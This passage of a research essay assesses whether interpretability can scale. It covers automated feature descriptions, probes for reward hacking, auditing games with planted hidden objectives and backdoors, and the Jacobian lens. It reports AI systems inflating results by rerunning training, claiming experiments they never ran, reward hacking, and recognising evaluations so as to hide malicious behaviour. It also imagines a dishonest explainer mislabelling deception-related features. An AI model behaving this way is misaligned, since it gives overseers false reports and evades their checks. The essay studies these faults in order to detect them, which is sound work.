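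These figures leave out the cost of training the autoencoder, which rises steeply with its accuracy, and cover only descriptions based on examples. An agent that runs experiments is much more expensive. If it used ten cents' worth of computing on each feature, a billion features would cost $100 million, about as much as training GPT-4.

How fast the cost of describing neurons grows matters more than the initial cost. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Training it would take 10,000 times as much compute if the data grew in proportion to the parameters, or 100 times as much if the data stayed fixed. The cost of describing every neuron therefore grows roughly as training compute to the power 0.39 in the first case and 0.78 in the second. Because both powers are below 1, this cost would fall relative to the cost of training as models grow.

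This assumes that the price of each description stays the same. It will rise if larger networks need more capable proposers, as OpenAI's results on GPT-2 suggest they might, and fall if models of a given ability keep getting cheaper.

### Describing components and explaining how they interact

Labeling every component would still leave their interactions unexplained, and there are many more interactions than components. The 16 million features in one layer of GPT-4 form 128 trillion pairs. At the same price per description, describing every pair would cost about $26 billion, compared with $3,200 for describing every feature. Even pairs wouldn't be enough, because a threshold can make one input matter only when certain others are active. A feature that depends on 20 others, each of which can be on or off, could face about a million combinations.

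Most pairs never interact, so nobody would describe them all. Attribution graphs already pick out the strongest links on one prompt, but a person then spends an hour or two reading each graph, which is the expensive step. If an agent could read a graph for a dollar, a developer could explain a million prompts for a million dollars, a small sum compared with the cost of training.

If AI systems explained a million of a model's answers one at a time, someone would still have to work out which explanations involve the same procedure, when the model uses that procedure, and where it fails. Nanda and colleagues had to do this for modular addition, and they needed an insight about rotations that no list of neuron labels contained. Whether AI can take over this work depends on how good it is at research.

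### How much AI speeds up research

The most detailed outside evidence on this question comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that make them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff and studied internal data.

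METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate uses METR's main index of benchmark scores. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

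Outsiders can't check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers saw signs that this might come soon.

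The assessment is about making models more capable, and nobody seems to have measured how much AI has accelerated interpretability. AI could speed up the two by different amounts. Suppose an interpretability project takes a year, with 60 per cent of the time spent writing code and running experiments and the rest spent deciding what the results mean. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the project takes five and a half months. Developers working at twice their old pace would make eleven months' worth of progress in that time instead of twelve, so researchers would hardly have gained on them. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take nearly five months.

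### Work that a computer can score

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could carry out a whole research project on its own. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a way of improving a trained model. Epoch AI compared their techniques with a method humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that method. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by adapting methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not help. Two newer models, which seemed to have memorised the paper, came closer to the human method's improvement but did not match it, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

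Both original models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Suppose a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and a reader who sees only that run will think the method works.

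This task had a numerical target, and Epoch AI's researchers could detect the exaggeration by examining the runs. Explanation often lacks such a target. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents have advanced mainly on narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, and that much AI research isn't like that. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

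*Prospects for Alignment Automation* presents interpretability as more promising to automate than other safety research, because software can check some kinds of progress. An agent can try thousands of descriptions and keep those that predict activations best, or search for a smaller circuit that preserves a model's answers. The post predicts useful progress from this, though perhaps only on safety problems with well-specified objectives.

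The limit is real because each of those scores can improve without anyone finding the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues could run decisive tests once they had thought of rotations, but until then they had no score to measure their progress. An agent also can't easily tell whether it has chosen the right behaviour to explain, or whether a leftover error is noise or a second mechanism. AI will probably speed up the testing of proposed mechanisms more than the discovery of good ones, at least until it gets better at open-ended research.

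### Trusting the explainer

Errors in automated explanations can be hard to notice. Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist, built MechEvalAgent to check interpretability research done by AI agents. It checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, he describes agents claiming to have done ablation studies that did not appear in the code. He thinks automation won't advance the field unless evaluation is also automated to some extent, but researchers don't yet have the tools to test automated evaluators.

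Testing many explanations also lets some meaningless ones pass by chance. Méloux and colleagues attribute the dead-salmon result to a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. If a meaningless description had one chance in a thousand of passing a test, a billion of them would produce about a million false successes. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

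People couldn't read all the AI-written descriptions. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 500 working years to read a billion descriptions of 15 words each. People would need another AI system to choose which ones to read, and they would have to trust that choice too.

The explainer is usually a large network that nobody has explained, and using another network to explain it would raise the same problem again. The best solution is to test the explainer's predictions, so that people don't have to trust it. If an agent reports that suppressing a certain feature will stop a model from recognising when it is being tested, an engineer can suppress the feature and check whether the model still does so. The result comes from the model under study, so it is informative even if the agent is unreliable or dishonest, as long as the engineer runs the experiment with ordinary software instead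 of asking the agent for the result.

This answers the objection for claims that someone tests. Checking a random sample is weaker, because it measures the average quality of the descriptions. If a dishonest explainer mislabelled only the 20 features most relevant to deception, out of a billion features in total, a random check of 300 descriptions would have about a six-in-a-million chance of including any of them. Checkers would have to start from the behaviour that worries them and look for the features that affect it, without relying on the labels.

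They could also use an older, weaker explainer that is less likely to be able to deceive consistently. It is uncertain whether this would work. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different networks represent the world in similar ways. OpenAI's work on GPT-2 gives some reason for doubt, since more capable explainers wrote better descriptions, but all of those explainers were far more capable than GPT-2.

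Testing how well an explanation predicts a feature's activations can still miss what the user of the explanation needs. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, judges an explanation by whether it lets an expert see when something is wrong. Its example is a family doctor who receives a prediction from an AI system. A description that predicts a feature's activations 95 per cent of the time could fail that standard if the doctor's patient fell in the other 5 per cent. Researchers can easily test explanations against this standard by giving doctors a mixture of sound and faulty predictions, with and without the explanations, and counting how many of the faults they catch.

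## Whether partial understanding finds real faults in models

A doctor can catch a faulty prediction without knowing the algorithm behind it, and a developer may likewise be able to catch a fault in a model. If partial knowledge of internals is enough to find faults, interpretability's usefulness could keep pace with scaling even while it explains a shrinking share of each model. Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme and Anthropic's new priorities both rest on this hope. How realistic it is depends on what the developer wants to know. Looking for a fault that somebody has already described, such as cheating on tests, is easier than looking for one that nobody has thought of, and showing that a model has no serious fault is harder still.

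### Faults that people can already describe

When people can describe a fault, they can collect examples of it and train a probe. A linear probe takes an activation h and computes

score = w · h + b

Training chooses w and b so that the score is positive on examples of the fault and negative on everything else. Alternatively, the same calculation can use a few features from a sparse autoencoder in place of h. There was good reason to expect this to work better on unfamiliar data. If the harmful prompts in a training set happen to be short, a probe may learn partly to detect short prompts, whereas a feature for harmful intent, if the autoencoder has one, should also be active on long harmful prompts.

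In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data, including jailbreaks. Linear probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Detectors that used a single sparse autoencoder feature did noticeably worse even on familiar prompts. Adding more features fixed that problem, but these detectors still did worse than the probes on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several. In the same year, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than 100 datasets and also found no consistent advantage for autoencoders.

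These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect known faults. They are weaker evidence about whether autoencoders can discover new ones, because the probes learned from labelled examples, which don't exist for faults nobody has noticed. A 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and colleagues makes this distinction, recommending autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones.

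Probes have since become a practical tool for detecting at least one known fault. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's researchers built probes that detect this signal as the model works, and they consider the July attack on Hugging Face an unusually stark example of reward hacking.

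Even a good probe's flags need a further check. Suppose that one agent run in 1,000 involves reward hacking, and that a probe catches 90 per cent of those runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. In a million runs, it would flag 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8 per cent of its flags would be correct, but reviewers would have about 11,000 runs to check instead of a million. The probe would be very useful for monitoring, but not accurate enough to punish a model or stop its work automatically.

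Building a probe for a newly described fault still takes time, because somebody has to gather examples. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could detect such faults without any training. Depending on the test, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate each one most, its automatic description and what it adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore look most useful after a fault has been described but before a trained detector is ready.

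Detecting a fault doesn't always give developers a way to remove it. An ordinary steering vector pushes a model in the same direction regardless of the text, while a neuron adds its output vector only in contexts that activate its gate. Shone and Dunlap steered a model with neurons' output vectors and changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues report a less encouraging result in *Ghost Hunt*, where they tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Steering along a direction taken from an Anthropic probe for detecting such models worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. They also found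 that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so two steering methods that appear equally good on one test may not be equally good on another.

### Faults that the auditors have to discover

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran what they called an auditing game to test whether auditors could find a planted fault without being told what it was.

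The planted fault concerned reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in these networks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws. The model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and it also exploited flaws that it had not been trained to exploit. It had apparently acquired the general objective of producing whatever reward models would score highly.

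Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data.

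The game can't isolate the autoencoders' contribution because it changed two things at once. The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, which contained documents describing the invented flaws. A fifth team with the data but not the weights would have helped to show what access to the internals added. The sample is also tiny, and three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent.

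Later versions replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent working alone found the same objective in 13 per cent of its attempts. An agent that pooled the findings of many parallel investigations succeeded in 42 per cent.

Early in 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues broadened the test with AuditBench, a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. They gave an auditing agent different sets of tools to measure how much each tool helped. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model prompts, especially when another AI system wrote a wide variety of them. Some tools that worked well when tested alone didn't help the agent at all. The agent may have failed to recognise useful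 clues or follow them up.

A newer result is more favourable to examining models' internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their method for describing activations in words, and these agents could succeed without the misaligned model's training data, which every winning human team in the original game had. This is better evidence about internals than the original game because the agents had no telltale documents to find, but the fault was still planted.

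Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to have a fault. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the version before fine-tuning helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Some of the models had backdoors, and others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The rest had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that never mention it.

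Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original works partly because fine-tuning mostly reuses what neurons already do, so a description of a neuron in the original model is still a fair guide to its role in the new one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 459,000 neurons, so an auditor who starts with the few that changed most has far less to read. The method requires an earlier version without the fault. Developers have earlier versions of their own models, but the comparison could miss a fault that arose in the original training, because both versions would have it.

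### Reading words from the middle of a model

Both parts of Shone and Dunlap's study used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what neurons add to the residual stream. Researchers can also use the lens to look for faults directly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced it in July 2026 with a comparison to the small part of the brain's activity that people can notice and describe. For each layer, the lens lists the words that the model's current activations make it more likely to say, immediately or later.

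*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, defines the lens in two steps. The first measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer l and token position t affects the final layer at a position t′, which can be the same position or any later one:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

The average runs over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts. The result is one matrix for each layer. To read an activation h_l, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own output step:

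lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Here norm is a rescaling step, and W_U holds the weights that turn the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The averaging matters because an activation can affect a word for reasons specific to one sentence. For example, a direction might raise the score of "counting" by 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 in three contexts, and change the score of "John" by 1.2, −1.1 and −0.1. The average changes are 0.5 for "counting" and zero for "John". The lens would therefore connect the direction with counting but not with "John", because its effect on "John" depends on the context.

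When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted. As it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. On other inputs, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to give it hidden instructions.

A plausible word is not proof that the model uses the concept, so the researchers also changed the activations. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at a given layer. Take the directions v₁ for "France" and v₂ for "China", and write an activation as

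h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + r

where r is everything at right angles to both. Swapping the two coefficients gives

h′ = c₂v₁ + c₁v₂ + r

If swapping the word changes the model's answer from Paris to Beijing, the model was using what the reading described. If the answer stays the same, the word may have been a by-product.

The researchers also suppressed all of the lens's strongly active directions at once. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those directions undid most of the improvement. These experiments are good evidence that the lens finds concepts that affect what models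 do.

The results most relevant to audits come from two models trained to misbehave. One sought high scores from flawed reward models, much like the model in the auditing game, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In tests of Claude, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes revealed that the model recognised an evaluation, and removing the directions for those words could bring out malicious behaviour that the test had missed. An auditor might have recognised these words without being told the fault, although they are easier to pick out for someone who already knows it.

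A lens always ranks some word first, even when its list means nothing. Someone who reads ten words at each of 40 layers for 1,000 tokens sees 400,000 words. If one in 10,000 is alarming by chance, the reader gets 40 false leads. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* tells readers to expect false positives. Readings from roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly noise. The basic lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name.

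The J-lens doesn't work equally well on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares it with the logit lens, an older tool that applies the output step directly to a middle layer. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and neither more data nor tuning changed the outcome. A much larger model may organise its reasoning differently, so this result doesn't overturn the experiments on Claude, but researchers need to test the lens on each new model before they rely on it.

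Some of the noise can be removed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that a few token positions contribute very noisy measurements and corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

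The lens takes little enough compute to keep up with new models. Calculating it directly requires one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens, that means processing about 2 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train the model. Tracing circuits by hand has never come close to that ratio. The lens needs so little compute because it shows only which concepts are present, without recovering the algorithm.

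### Release assessments and incident investigations

Developers now use these tools on models they intend to sell. The best-documented case is Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their descriptions of activations partly by varying the prompts.

Der, Kamath and Thompson explain in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* that Anthropic's researchers typically find transcripts that worry them, then look for the important features active in those transcripts. These features often represent something more general, such as distress or awareness of being evaluated. Researchers can then use them as probes to monitor other transcripts, or build attribution graphs to see how the behaviour came about. Sparse autoencoders thus help researchers turn a single strange case into a fault they can describe and search for, which is a better use for them than the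 one Google DeepMind tested.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests, which Nanda discusses in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, followed a similar course, and the suspicious zero was the warning sign. But researchers already knew to look for evaluation awareness. It is much harder to find a published case in which a commercial model's internals gave the first sign of an entirely new kind of fault.

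According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. The breaches seem to have prompted OpenAI's interest. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition, but it will now work inside OpenAI.

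OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. According to its paragraph on Goodfire, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, with the main objective of "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Their findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

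Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting the help, but he thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That description fits, because Goodfire is helping to debug training, and OpenAI hasn't asked it to assess whether the finished model is safe. The debugging is valuable, but the public also needs that assessment. The arrangement does suggest that OpenAI expects partial understanding to be useful during training, when faults can still be corrected. No results are available yet.

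### Showing that a fault is absent

A search that finds no fault in a model is reassuring only if it would probably have found one that was there. In ZURB's *You can see inside the model now you still can't trust it*, Tom McGrath of Goodfire says that a concept the J-lens doesn't show may still be present, and that an audit needs more of a guarantee.

The auditing results allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit should reassure a developer. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If the audit catches three-quarters of such objectives, as the human teams did, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.7 per cent. With the pooled AI agents' catch rate of 42 per cent, it lowers the chance to 6.1 per cent, and with the single agent's 13 per cent, to 8.8 per cent.

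To bring the chance down to 0.1 per cent, the audit would have to catch 99.1 per cent of hidden objectives. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would require catching about 330 planted objectives in a row. No published test comes near this. Even if one did, planted faults might be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors had more success with behaviours planted through documents, the method used in the auditing game, than with those planted through examples of the behaviour. Models may also learn to evade such tools.

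The evidence that partial understanding finds real faults is therefore strong for known faults, where probes that need little compute already work well, and moderate for unknown ones, where most successes involve deliberately planted faults. It doesn't show that a model has no dangerous faults. Barez and colleagues are cautious even about easier goals. They write that it's unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly, and they list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using mechanistic methods.

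Developers can still make narrower claims that a fault is absent. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, where it will assess several claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. That claim covers a past period, and people and software can search the records from it. A reliable probe could help with the search even if nobody understood the rest of the model, but finding no such attempts would not show how the same model would act in a new situation.
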